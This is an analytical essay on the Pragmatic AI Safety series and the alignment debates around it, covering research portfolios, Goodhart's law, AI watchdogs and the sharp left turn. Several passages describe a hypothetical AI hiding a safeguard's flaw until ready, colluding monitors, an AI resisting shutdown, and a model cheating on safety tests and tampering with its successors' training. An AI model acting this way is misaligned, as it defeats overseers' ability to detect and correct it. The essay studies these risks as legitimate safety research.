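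Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20%. One project is certain to cut it to 15%. Another has an even chance of cutting it to 10% and otherwise does nothing. Both leave an overall risk of 15% (for the second, 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20%), so there is no reason to prefer the safe project. If the second had a 60% chance of success, it would be the better choice, even though it would fail 40% of the time.

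Hendrycks and Woodside pointed out that a single bet might fail, but the commenter was right that this is not enough to justify spreading bets, because a collection of safe but mediocre projects could leave the risk higher. The commenter still leaned towards a varied portfolio, but wanted the argument to depend on how much each extra researcher adds to an area and on what each person is good at.

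Suppose a community has N researchers, and f₁(x₁) is the expected reduction in risk when x₁ of them work in area 1. It wants to make

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … as large as possible, with x₁ + x₂ + … = N.

Under diminishing returns, each new researcher in an area adds less than the one before. The best allocation is then the one where an extra researcher would add the same amount in every area that has anyone working in it:

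f₁′(x₁) = f₂′(x₂) = …

If an extra person would add more in one area than in another, the community could do better by moving someone.

For example, the table compares three ways to divide 100 researchers between two areas, where area A is twice as promising as area B. The units are arbitrary, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Researchers in A and B | Diminishing returns: 2√a + √b | Increasing returns: 2a² + b² |
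|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 20.0 | 20,000 |
| 80 and 20 | 22.4 | 13,200 |
| 50 and 50 | 21.2 | 7,500 |

With diminishing returns, the community should put 20 people into the worse area, even though the calculation assumes no aversion to variance. It should put everyone into the better area if returns increase. So diminishing returns justify diversification despite the objection, but they don't justify equal shares.

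Either pattern is plausible. The commenter expected returns to increase at first, because it is very hard to do research completely alone, and to diminish later. Safety was so small compared with machine learning as a whole that it was hard to say when returns would start to diminish. Alignment work might also reduce existential risk only once it is fully mature. If a method needs 60 researchers before it works at all, a community of 100 should finish one method rather than leave two half-finished.

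Individuals can often produce a sensible spread without aiming for one. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to look for problems that are important, neglected and tractable on the margin, which means asking what one more person would add. In the example with diminishing returns, if 90 people are already in A and 10 in B, the next person does more good in B. But if 40 people from A notice this and move at once, they overshoot. Hendrycks and Mazeika say this method suits an individual but not a whole community or a grantmaker, since a crowded problem becomes neglected if everybody leaves. Personal ability also matters. The commenter was much more productive at interpretability than at anything else they had tried, and someone like that should probably stay put even when another area is short of people.

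### Learning from several attempts

Spreading effort also helps people find out what works. Suppose approach A has a 60% chance of being sound and approach B has a 40% chance, independently, and the community has the resources to develop only one of them fully. If it picks A immediately, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it can first try both on a small scale and see which is sound, it fails only when both are unsound, so it succeeds 76% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.6). The trials would be worth running even if the time and money they used lowered that figure by a tenth, to about 68%.

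This depends on the trials being informative and on the community having the time and willingness to switch. Willingness may be the hardest part for researchers who have spent years on one approach.

The 76% figure depends on the approaches having unrelated weaknesses. As with overlapping monitors, a second approach adds little if it fails whenever the first one does. Two research groups with different names may both assume, for instance, that a model's written reasoning is honest. Hendrycks and Woodside said that diversification works as long as the answers to the field's big questions are not "highly negatively correlated". For bets of this kind that is backwards, because the best project to pair with another is one that succeeds exactly when the other fails. Perhaps they were thinking of projects that undermine each other.

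Nanda made a similar case for varied safeguards in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He wanted "a portfolio of different things", each meant to give people more confidence that their systems are safe. The reasoning is the same as for defence in depth and does not depend on disliking variance.

### When one weak factor spoils the rest

Another reason Hendrycks and Woodside gave for working on several things at once was that the factors behind safety multiply together. A method for aligning AI achieves little if it costs too much to use, if the first company to build AGI has a poor safety culture, or if somebody else releases a dangerous system.

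Suppose that success requires a sound method, a company willing to use it, and competitors who do not undo the benefit, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, each given that the ones before it hold. The chance of success is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162.

Adding 0.1 to the weakest factor raises the product from 0.162 to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243, while adding 0.1 to one of the strong factors raises it only to 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The first gain is 4.5 times as large, so improving the weak factor is the better choice unless it takes more than 4.5 times the resources.

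Taken by itself, this is a reason to concentrate on the weakest factor until it has caught up. Hendrycks and Woodside argue for diversification because, they say, a community that works only on the most important factor is "essentially setting everything else to zero". That would be true if nobody else worked on the other factors, but governments, lawyers and campaigners still work on regulation when alignment researchers ignore it. In the example, the two strong factors stay at 0.9 each even if the community ignores them. The warning is much more serious for work that nobody else is doing, such as looking for ways to detect deception in advanced models.

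The model also applies only to things that must all go right. When methods compete to do the same job, one success may be enough. If two methods have independent chances of 0.6 and 0.2, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. Adding 0.1 to the stronger method raises this to 0.76, while adding it to the weaker one raises it only to 0.72. A community might therefore do well to support its best technical methods and improve its worst institutional conditions. Hendrycks and Woodside argued for diversifying in both cases, without distinguishing between them.

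### Where very large effects come from

In the fourth post, Hendrycks and Woodside moved from discussing the community to discussing individual researchers. A few people and papers have far more influence than the rest, as the citation figures in their second post suggest. Hendrycks and Woodside called this "tail impact", after the far end of a statistical distribution, and described three processes that produce it.

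The first argument again concerns multiplication. The sum of several normally distributed quantities is also normally distributed, so extreme results are rare, whereas their product has a long-tailed distribution. Pragmatic AI Safety argues that a researcher's output depends on time, drive, computing power, collaborators and their effectiveness, taste, cognitive ability and creativity, and that many of these factors multiply. Someone 20% above average on eight such factors would produce about 4.3 times the average (1.2⁸), while someone with excellent taste but no free time would produce nothing. The series concludes that employers should not select people on one quality, and that a team of mathematics olympiad medallists might do worse than a team with more varied skills. This is useful for hiring and might persuade a researcher to find a collaborator before buying more computing power, but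 it does not help anyone choose which problem to work on.

They also pointed to preferential attachment, such as the Matthew effect among researchers, and advised doing well early in a career, though most students already want to do that. The process has more practical consequences for fields, since early research shapes what later researchers build on. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a report for the US Department of Defense estimating that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. The designers of many early internet protocols did not plan for security, and engineers have been patching the protocols ever since. A researcher might reasonably choose a new problem over an established one for this reason, although most new problems never attract the later researchers who would make an early start valuable.

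Of the three, *Pragmatic AI Safety* offers only the "edge of chaos" as a way to choose projects. The phrase comes from the study of complex systems, where it means the region between rigid order and disorder. In research, it means a problem that is no longer hopelessly confused but still has easy discoveries left. The series' main example is inventing a metric.

This description is easier to apply afterwards than beforehand. In the TASTE experiment, researchers could hardly agree on which of two safety proposals was better, so they would probably also disagree about which problems were at the edge. But the post breaks the idea down into questions a researcher can answer: whether the area has changed much in the past year, whether anyone has nearly made something work, and whether it is still unclear which changes to a method will succeed. The post also suggests doing only one or two unusual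 things in each project, and keeping a list of ideas that do not work yet, to check again whenever models improve. The list is probably the best of this advice. It takes almost no effort, and because better models keep making old ideas possible, it should sometimes help a researcher notice an opening before other people do.

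## Is it a mistake to plan for an all-powerful AI?

In much of traditional alignment research, researchers start by assuming a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, and ask how anyone could make it safe. In the fourth post, Hendrycks and Woodside called this asymptotic reasoning because it takes some quantity to its limit, as a mathematician does when asking how a curve behaves at infinity. They considered it useful but thought that not every research agenda should be based on it.

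Imagining an AI with unlimited abilities can mislead both pessimists and optimists. A pessimist might reject a safeguard because an infinitely powerful adversary would defeat it. An optimist might see no need to teach AI systems about ethics, since a sufficiently intelligent one would understand ethics anyway. Hendrycks and Woodside replied that a system could still judge unfamiliar situations differently from people, and that another AI might look for and exploit mistakes in its judgment.

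### What the assumption leaves out

Nobody in 2022 had a superintelligence to experiment on, or knew what kind of system might become one. A researcher who starts by planning for one therefore gets few signs of whether an idea is working, and tends to look for a mathematical guarantee instead. Hendrycks and Woodside thought such guarantees would be very hard to get for deep learning. Computer security can work without them. Much of the internet relied on RSA encryption, although nobody had proved it unbreakable. Even a proof can contain an error that goes unnoticed for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw.

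Starting from a finished superintelligence also encourages researchers to think about adding safety afterwards instead of building it into earlier systems. Hendrycks and Woodside expected the greatest danger during wars, races and other tense periods, when people take more risks. They quoted the economist Milton Friedman's remark that what people do in a crisis depends on the ideas that are lying around, and they wanted simple, well-tested safety methods to be among those ideas.

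Asymptotic arguments usually involve one superintelligence facing humanity. In practice there might be several, and some might restrain the others. An AI might also surpass people at only one task, such as designing biological weapons, and threaten humanity's existence well before anyone built a superintelligence. This is probably the hardest case for a purely asymptotic approach, because a method designed for a superintelligence could arrive too late.

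### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. A better-known version of Goodhart's law leaves out "tends": when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Alignment researchers apply the law to an AI's objective, which is usually a proxy for what people want. For example, an AI that maximises the number of smiling people might drug everyone to make them smile.

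Hendrycks and Woodside accepted that objectives collapsing under optimization pressure was a serious problem, but thought people often overstated it. If every objective collapsed this way, nobody could safely direct a powerful AI at anything. Goodhart's observation does not show that every objective does.

A simple model shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose an AI gives each option a score

P = V + E,

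where V is the option's real value and E is the error in the proxy. Choosing the highest score favours large errors as well as large values. If V and E are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and the same spread, an option that scores P has an average real value of P/2. Half of the score is error, but a higher score still means a better result. If a few options have enormous errors, on the other hand, the highest scores come almost entirely from E, and more optimisation brings hardly any real benefit.

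An optimiser is most dangerous when it can reach options where the proxy is badly wrong. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that as AI systems become more powerful, people must either reduce the proxy's errors or make them harder to exploit. They proposed continually refining the objective and including several different goods in it. A pessimist can accept this reasoning and still expect the worst, because a more capable AI can reach more options, including ones nobody thought of when choosing the proxy.

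### Opposing systems

Hendrycks and Woodside thought AI systems could check each other. Their suggestions included AI watchdogs, lie detectors, and filters that block attempts to gain power. Similar checks restrain people and companies. Companies pursue profit, but in many societies they do not have their competitors' managers killed, because a government would punish them. The framers of the US constitution likewise assumed that politicians would be ambitious and set their ambitions against one another.

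Hendrycks and Woodside thought AI systems could help defend against other AI systems if no system was far more capable than all the others and the systems did not collude. They thought asymptotic reasoning obscured the first condition, since it treats both attacker and defender as "highly capable" and ignores the gap between them. The rates of improvement also matter. If a defending AI starts out twice as capable as an attacking one, but the attacker improves by 10% a month and the defender by 5%, the attacker catches up in about 15 months. Hendrycks and Woodside saw no decisive reason to expect attackers to be far ahead of defenders. They worried more about collusion, and hoped that research on honesty would make it less likely.

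An EA Forum commenter objected that a group of AIs monitoring one another is itself an AI system that somebody has to align. The objection is fair if the group has to run everything. A monitor with a narrower job is easier to test, but its designers still have to know that it reports what it detects.

### Rules and standards

The computer scientist Stuart Russell compared controlling an AI to writing tax law. People have been writing tax laws for 6,000 years, and others still find ways around them. Russell concluded that an AI more intelligent than its makers would get around any rules they set for it.

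Hendrycks and Woodside agreed about rules but thought standards were different. A rule is precise enough that everyone can know in advance how it applies, so ordinary software can calculate a tax bill. A standard uses terms such as "reasonable" or "good faith", which somebody has to interpret in each case. They argued that when a guilty defendant escapes a murder conviction, it is usually because the court lacked or misread the evidence, and seldom because of a loophole in the definition of murder. Neural networks can learn vague concepts, so an AI judge could apply standards to another AI. In the fourth post, they imagined a "moral parliament" of ethical theories doing this.

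The Pragmatic AI Safety series is wrong to say that tax law consists only of rules. American courts also apply a standard that lets them disregard a transaction with no real purpose except avoiding tax. This partly supports the series' case, because it suggests that lawmakers need standards where rules fail. But large companies still avoid a great deal of tax, so letting judges apply a standard does not solve the whole problem.

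A standard moves the weak point from the wording to the judge. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged this when they wrote that standards work only if the optimiser is not too much more intelligent than whoever applies them. Attackers can also fool an AI judge, as they can other neural networks, by altering its inputs, and the second post reported slow progress on preventing this.

### What is 99.99% worth?

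Hendrycks and Woodside treated safety as a matter of degree. Humanity either goes extinct or doesn't, but the probability of extinction can be anywhere between zero and one, and they thought improving a system from 99.9% to 99.99% safe would be highly valuable. Some alignment researchers argue instead that a safeguard with any flaw is worthless, because a superintelligence will find the flaw.

If each use of a system is an independent trial, the chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure is

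0.999^1000 ≈ 37% at 99.9% safety, and

0.9999^1000 ≈ 90% at 99.99% safety.

The better system also falls to 37% after 10,000 uses, so developers have to keep improving. A civilisation that faces a 1% risk of catastrophe every year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. If the risk starts at 1% and halves each year, its chance of surviving indefinitely is about 98%. Hendrycks and Woodside had this kind of continual improvement in mind.

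The main objection is that an intelligent adversary looks for the failures, so the trials are not independent. Suppose a safeguard fails against one plan in 10,000, and an AI considers 50,000 plans and can tell privately which ones would work. The chance that it finds at least one is 1 − 0.9999^50,000, or about 99.3%. It can behave perfectly until it is ready to use that plan, so developers would learn almost nothing from its good record.

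The result is quite different if the AI has to try its plans to find out whether they work. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 1% risk that somebody notices and shuts the system down for good. The chance that it succeeds before anyone catches it is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%.

The safeguard has the same flaw in both cases, but in the second the AI takes a risk by looking for it, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Woodside wanted. They borrowed the approach from the military and from computer security, where defenders try to make attacks take more resources because they cannot make them impossible. They also wanted safety features to be cheaper and easier to use, so that more developers would adopt them. How much the deterrent helps against a very capable AI depends on how well the AI can predict the defences without testing them.

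### The first critical try

The complaint that asymptotic thinkers demand perfection does not apply to Yudkowsky or to Nate Soares, who ran Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, which lists 43 reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, on 5 June 2022, between the fourth and fifth posts of the series. He did not ask for a proof of safety, and wrote that he would accept a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. In *A central AI alignment problem*, published later that month, Soares called the search for provable guarantees "silly".

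Yudkowsky argues that developers can make mistakes with weak systems and correct them, but at some point they will run a system that could kill everyone. If that system is misaligned, they do not get another try. They also cannot train it by letting it attack its operators and then penalising it, so whatever they teach it under safe conditions has to hold under dangerous ones.

Yudkowsky expected some problems to appear only under dangerous conditions. A weak AI never has a real opportunity to overpower its makers, so they cannot observe what it would do with one. They could train the AI to behave well in a toy version of the situation, but he expected this to produce superficial patches that would fail in a much more intelligent system. A sudden gain in ability might also break many earlier safety measures at once.

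He thought that using only weak systems would not solve the problem, because somebody else would soon build a strong one. He estimated that two years after the first developer became able to destroy the world, five more would be able to. He therefore thought the first developer would need an aligned AI powerful enough to stop all the others, and he called stopping them a "pivotal act". If he is right, steady improvements to today's models are not enough unless they also work on a system that powerful.

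### The sharp left turn

Soares focused on one part of this argument, the claim that an AI's capabilities will extend further beyond its training than its alignment will. His example is a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains an AI in many video games. The AI learns to follow instructions in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. It also answers moral questions well, and the company decides that alignment was easy.

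Then the AI begins to do well far outside anything it trained on, in subjects such as physics and psychology. Soares called this a "sharp left turn". He expected the AI's skill at forming accurate beliefs to carry over, because the same habits of good reasoning help with almost every task. Yudkowsky had made a similar point, that training corrects false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but nothing corrects a goal that just happened to fit the training examples. The AI would no longer be willing to accept shutdown, since staying switched on helps with nearly any goal.

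Both men relied on human evolution as their main precedent. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, partly by giving them an appetite for sex. When people became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they kept the appetite and invented contraception instead of adopting reproduction as their goal.

Soares complained in July, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, that hardly anyone was working on this problem. He described much of the field as studying local features of current systems that had little to do with the later danger. His colleague Rob Bensinger applied the point to image classifiers, on which several of the series' proposals relied. He said that making a classifier more cautious was as different from making an advanced AI safe as building a safe bridge is from building a safe elevator. Rebecca Gorman, whose company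 was working on such classifiers, answered that nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive, so researchers had to reduce the problem to something they could start on immediately.

Soares did not object to pursuing many approaches at once. He wrote that if 200 people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches to the central problem, he might start to think the odds were favourable. But he would not have counted most of the Pragmatic AI Safety programme among those approaches.

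His view is hard to test in advance. He said that models' success at answering moral questions would be little evidence either way, and predicted that they would get better at alignment tests, which would give people a false sense of security. He could imagine changing his mind if researchers came to understand intelligence much better, or if AI systems passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not say what the thresholds were. He admitted this was inconvenient because people who doubted him would probably keep doubting until it was too late.

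### Can people learn before the critical try?

Another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano, replied to Yudkowsky on 19 June in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought Yudkowsky had conflated two claims. Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the idea that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. The methods Hendrycks and Woodside recommended have a chance if evidence from weaker systems carries over to the ones that could kill everyone. Otherwise, they could produce years of good results and then fail.

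Christiano expected a good deal to carry over. Developers could keep training an AI as it gradually became more intelligent, so they would not have to rely on one huge leap from safe to dangerous conditions. They could also study deception before an AI could use it to take control. He preferred to compare training to animal breeding rather than to evolution, because developers can deliberately select for the traits they want. He thought that if people had been breeding humans for friendliness all along, today's humans would quite likely be friendly.

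Christiano did not fully agree with the pragmatists. He shared Yudkowsky's view that many alignment projects avoided the main difficulties, partly because researchers drift towards tractable problems. Unlike people in most fields, who choose problems they have some hope of solving, alignment researchers chose theirs because it was important, with no guarantee that it could be solved. He also warned that companies could probably build profitable AI without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures might not force them to solve it in time.

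The EA Forum commenter who pointed out that people must survive failures to learn from them was making a version of Yudkowsky's objection. The commenter also doubted that systems theory applies to minds above the human level. That doubt is only partly justified, since a superintelligent AI would still depend on computers, electricity and some way to act. But that dependence doesn't necessarily mean people could use it to control the AI.

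A LessWrong commenter who disagreed with Soares gave a practical reason to experiment anyway. The commenter thought that humanity is probably doomed if safety needs deep ideas that nobody can reach by iteration, so people should bet that iteration works. This reasoning is tempting but risky. Christiano had warned against assuming that alignment is easy in some particular way, because even if it is easy, people will probably have guessed wrong about which way. Planning for favourable conditions is sensible only if someone keeps checking whether they hold.

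The dispute continued when Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticised one of the book's central arguments in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. He thinks people may be able to build increasingly powerful AI safely by controlling both its motivations and its options. Controlling its options is close to the cost-benefit approach of the fourth post.

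### Signs of carry-over

By 2026 AI had become much more capable without an obvious sharp left turn. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, the LessWrong writer lc argued that methods for aligning GPT-3 did not need to work on GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's current model, because developers only had to manage the change from one model to the next. lc also doubted that capabilities spread as readily as Yudkowsky had assumed, since companies were spending billions of dollars on training for particular kinds of task. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that each new generation of models still improved at most things at once, and that a model trained to be a better programmer also became a better lawyer.

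Another commenter pointed out that models can suddenly become dangerous even if their abilities improve steadily. If models are harmless below a score of zero, start at −50 and gain one point a month, the safety tests go well for 50 months. Then a model only slightly more capable than the last can cheat on the tests and tamper with the training of its successors. lc's argument therefore requires developers to recognise the dangerous step before they take it, or at least in time to undo it.

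Experiments have measured smaller kinds of carry-over, such as how well Chen and colleagues' training methods transfer to somewhat larger models. *aiXamine* (2026) compared open models of different sizes within the same family and found that larger ones generally behaved more safely, with diminishing returns above about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Differences in safety training mattered more than size, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that developers can influence how a more capable model behaves. But Soares had also predicted rising scores, so the result does not count against him.

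A more worrying result comes from *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026), in which researchers changed the form of requests while keeping their meaning, and adapted models to the new form. On larger open models, scores on ordinary tasks changed by at most four percentage points, while safety failures rose substantially. For a small model, Llama3-8B, the failure rate on one set of harmful requests rose from 14% to 66%. The models' usefulness carried over to the new form much better than their tendency to refuse harmful requests, which resembles Soares's claim on a small scale. But this is still far from a sharp left turn, because the models had not become more intelligent, and a failure to refuse a harmful request need not mean that a model has a harmful goal of its own.

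*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested more directly whether weaker models provide a warning about stronger ones. It studied how extra training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave in unrelated ways. Researchers trained forecasting systems on the results for 12 models, then tested them on 5 more capable ones, including GPT-4.1, using datasets the forecasters had not seen. A simple baseline predicts that a stronger model will misbehave if most of the 12 weaker ones did after the same training. A forecaster must beat this baseline to show that it has learned something useful about how misbehaviour changes with capability. Even a perfect score would show only that forecasts work across a modest gap in capability, since all 17 models were safe enough to experiment on and GPT-4.1 was well behind the best models of 2026.

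How much people supervise an AI may matter as much as how capable it is. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes examined the claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities, which is the opposite of Soares's view. He traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI systems would learn under close supervision or largely on their own, and ended up mostly pessimistic. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. If that continues, developers could lose the balance between attacker and defender that Hendrycks and Woodside required, even without a sharp left turn.

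## Can safety research avoid making AI more capable?

If attackers and defenders improve at the same rate, neither gains on the other. A safety method that makes every AI system more capable can have this effect, since people can use the same advance to build dangerous systems. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore wanted safety research to have as few capabilities externalities (side effects on general capabilities) as possible. The fourth post includes prediction, reasoning, planning and following instructions among general capabilities, but not specialised abilities such as modelling the climate.

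Before the series, safety researchers had not worried much about making AI more capable. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a forum post written during the debate over releasing OpenAI's GPT-2, reported some consensus that they didn't need to. The best argument was that somebody else would probably make the same advance within six months. The post's author mostly agreed, but suspected that researchers believed this partly because they wanted to continue their work, and knew of no thorough attempt to check whether it was true.

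### Above the line

The fourth post explains the problem with a graph of image classifiers. One axis shows each model's accuracy on ImageNet, and the other shows how well it detects anomalies, which are images unlike those in its training data. The measure of detection is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen anomalous image as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

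More accurate classifiers are generally better at detecting anomalies. A researcher could therefore raise AUROC, a measure of anomaly detection, just by building a better classifier, and call the result safety research. But the trend reaches only about 88% AUROC at perfect accuracy, which means the classifier would still rank a normal example as more anomalous than an actual anomaly in about 12% of pairs. To do better, researchers need methods that improve anomaly detection beyond what the trend predicts from accuracy. Hendrycks and Woodside called this differential progress.

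It can be written as

differential gain = safety gain − slope × capability gain,

where the slope is how much safety usually improves for each point of capability. The table assumes a slope of 0.5 and compares three invented methods, with all changes in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better classifier | +10 | +5 | 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 |
| A new detector on the same classifier | 0 | +5 | 5 − 0 = 5 |
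| A change that only weakens the classifier | −10 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |

The first method moves along the line, while the second moves above it. The third gets the same score as the second without detecting any additional anomalies, so researchers should report the changes in both safety and capabilities, not just the difference between them. Hendrycks and Woodside also did not want weaker models, because developers would be less likely to use them.

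Hendrycks and Mazeika turned this into a two-step rule. Researchers should measure how much a method advances its safety goal, then measure its effect on a proxy for general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or Atari scores. At a minimum, the method should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. More cautious researchers should look for methods that hardly affect general capabilities.

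Some researchers think they must build more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that safety researchers already had plenty of neglected problems to work on and could wait for others to build better models. They were also unconvinced by companies that cited their own good motives as a reason to race ahead. They doubted that such a company could reliably keep a large lead, and thought extra money might do more good in safety research. In the fourth post, they do allow that capability gains might become acceptable if safety research could no longer advance without them.

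Making AI safer can also speed up its development by making it easier to sell. Hendrycks and Woodside thought this effect was very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly. They added that anyone who refused to accept even this much acceleration would have to stop discussing existential risk, because that discussion also draws attention and investment to AI.

### Truth and preferences

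Some popular safety goals contain a capability. Hendrycks and Woodside divided truthfulness into three parts:

- Accuracy: the model's beliefs about the world are correct.
- Calibration: its confidence matches how often it is right. When a calibrated weather model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days.
- Honesty: it reports what it believes.

Hendrycks and Woodside counted calibration and honesty as safety goals and accuracy as a capability. A model can be honest but inaccurate if it repeats a false rumour that it believes. If it repeats the rumour knowing it is false, it is dishonest, and more knowledge will not make it honest. Hendrycks and Woodside also warned that a model built to seek the truth as well as possible would be a general research machine, which people would probably use to advance AI.

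Hendrycks and Woodside made a similar complaint about learning from human preferences, as models do in RLHF. People prefer smarter models, especially when they rate how useful an answer is, so a method that supporters hoped would teach models what people want can also make them more capable. A person who chooses the better of two summaries mostly provides information about how to summarise. Companies had been collecting such comparisons for years to improve translation, advertising and search. Hendrycks and Woodside concluded that learning preferences over a wide range of tasks often fails the externalities test.

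They recommended machine ethics instead, which means teaching models about concepts such as wellbeing, autonomy, promises and fairness. These concepts cover far less of what a model needs for ordinary tasks, so teaching them seemed less likely to improve general capabilities. They also thought ethical principles might carry over better to unfamiliar situations than people's inconsistent preferences. In practice, work on machine ethics can easily become work on general capabilities, because a model that judges actions by their consequences needs to predict those consequences. The series warned researchers not to work on this by building better general predictors.

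### A questionnaire for papers

Hendrycks and Mazeika's worksheet, the "x-risk sheet", has 15 questions. Eight concern a paper's long-term effects, six concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last lets researchers note any doubts. Researchers must name a way their work could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer. They also say whether people's general intelligence or education strongly predicts the ability being studied, which would suggest that smarter models will acquire it anyway.

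In some of the example sheets they filled in, Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge that safety research can also help capabilities. One sheet covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that Hendrycks and colleagues annotated to show which actions are immoral. To run their experiments faster, the team had changed a widely used software library so that it generated text more efficiently, which also helps capabilities research. They thought the effect was minor because other tools already did the same thing. In the sheet on adversarial training, a method of making image classifiers resist attacks, Hendrycks and Mazeika report that the method lowers ordinary accuracy and requires more computation to train, but that other researchers had used it to improve language models.

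Hendrycks and his collaborators used the form in later work. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) argues in its sheet that better forecasts could improve institutions' decisions and so lower the risk of conflicts that would speed up the use of AI in weapons. *Representation Engineering* (2023) answers the form's question about harm by suggesting that its methods might make people worry less about deceptive AI and so encourage companies or countries to race.

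Other researchers used it too. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) answers some of its questions and acknowledges that bad actors could use the framework to steer AI towards harmful goals. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), which proposes ways to catch mistakes in models that outperform people, claims only to help detect unsafe systems and does not recommend ways to build safe ones. The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* also set aside $50,000 for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI, the same amount as for the best papers.

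A forum commenter compared the sheet to the safety questionnaires that psychology students fill in before an experiment. The commenter recalled that most students did what they had planned and adjusted their answers just before the deadline. The commenter had spent about two years building a platform for forecasting AI, but stopped because the work did not seem to matter for alignment. They were unconvinced by the forecasting paper's sheet because, at that level of abstraction, almost any AI paper could claim to reduce existential risk. They also thought that if the sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to claim that their work helped.

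Woodside, replying as ThomasW, agreed that people would exploit questionnaires but thought they already exploited blog posts, social influence and vagueness more. Without the sheet, the forecasting researchers could still have told funders that their work was relevant to safety, and critics would have had no written argument to address. He wanted the sheet only for papers that claimed to be about safety or sought safety funding, and he expected reviewers to challenge the answers.

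That is a reasonable defence of writing the argument down. But the sheet does not require any measurements, although Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring both safety and capabilities in the same paper. Researchers can decide whether to tick the boxes about capabilities without running an experiment.

### The argument with Christiano

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, thought the rule about externalities was a mistake. He and Hendrycks argued about it in early 2023, in the comments under a transcript of an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman had said that progress on capabilities had helped OpenAI make its systems safer, and that progress on safety had helped make them more capable.

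Christiano rejected this as a reason to go faster. He wrote that what matters is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability. Weak systems were never going to kill everyone, he argued, so reaching the dangerous level sooner does not help. But he thought safety researchers who avoided all work that improved capabilities would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays in AI progress.

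He proposed judging a project roughly by

value = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI,

where X is how much safety progress it would take to make up for one unit of acceleration. One project might produce 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities, and another 1 unit of safety and no capabilities. The first is better if 10 − X is greater than 1, so X would have to be at least 9 to justify avoiding it. Christiano had not seen a reasonable calculation from the safety community that put the cost so high. His own rough guess was that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored externalities completely, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%.

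Hendrycks accepted that results should be judged by the balance between safety and capabilities, but he did not think this was a good rule for making decisions. Researchers are uncertain about the effects of their work, and they have strong incentives to build more capable models and persuade themselves that this is safe. If the first project in Christiano's example really produces only 2 units of safety, it is the worse choice whenever X is above 1. A simple rule against externalities protects people from such errors, and Hendrycks thought it particularly important if safety research was to grow to include many people.

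He also argued that the rule would not restrict safety research much. Most research on adversarial robustness did not improve general capabilities, nor did work on anomaly detection or hidden malicious behaviour. He could not name a leading model whose accuracy came from interpretability research. If robustness ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, he wrote, many capabilities researchers would start working on it, and safety researchers should move to something else.

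Christiano replied that good robustness work would make AI products more valuable, because unreliability was a major obstacle to using them. He said the same of work that stopped models from confidently stating falsehoods. Hendrycks answered that his rule covered only making a model generally capable, not making a product valuable.

The distinction makes the rule easier to apply, but it weakens his best example. Hendrycks argued that OpenAI's alignment team had hastened the arrival of ChatGPT by developing InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with RLHF to follow instructions. ChatGPT then pushed Google to compete harder and drew billions of dollars into AI. This harm came largely through investment and competition, so an unusually honest and reliable chatbot might have had the same effect without scoring higher on any measure of general capabilities.

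Christiano blamed the publicity more than the research. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for experiments without attracting much attention. He was more sympathetic to a narrower rule that researchers should not build larger models just to study safety problems sooner. They can do that work when such models arrive anyway, whereas a permanent ban on research with externalities would rule some of that research out entirely.

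Other commenters suspected that safety researchers influenced capabilities disproportionately because they tried to imagine advanced AI and had ideas beyond making networks larger. Christiano thought the field already overvalued clever ideas. He considered OpenAI's training of GPT-3 the clearest case in which people concerned about safety had sped up AI, and said some of them had intended it as a capabilities advance.

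### What did RLHF speed up?

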